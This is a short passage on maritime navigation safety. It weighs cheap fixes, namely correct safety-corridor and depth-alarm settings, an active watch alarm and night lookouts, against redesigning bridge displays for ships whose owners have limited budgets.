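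No trial has compared these options on ships. An owner with a limited budget could reasonably begin with cheap fixes, such as setting the safety corridor and depth alarms properly, keeping the watch alarm on and posting a lookout at night. Redesigning the displays may have to wait for the next ship, and until then officers have to use their existing equipment to find the faults.
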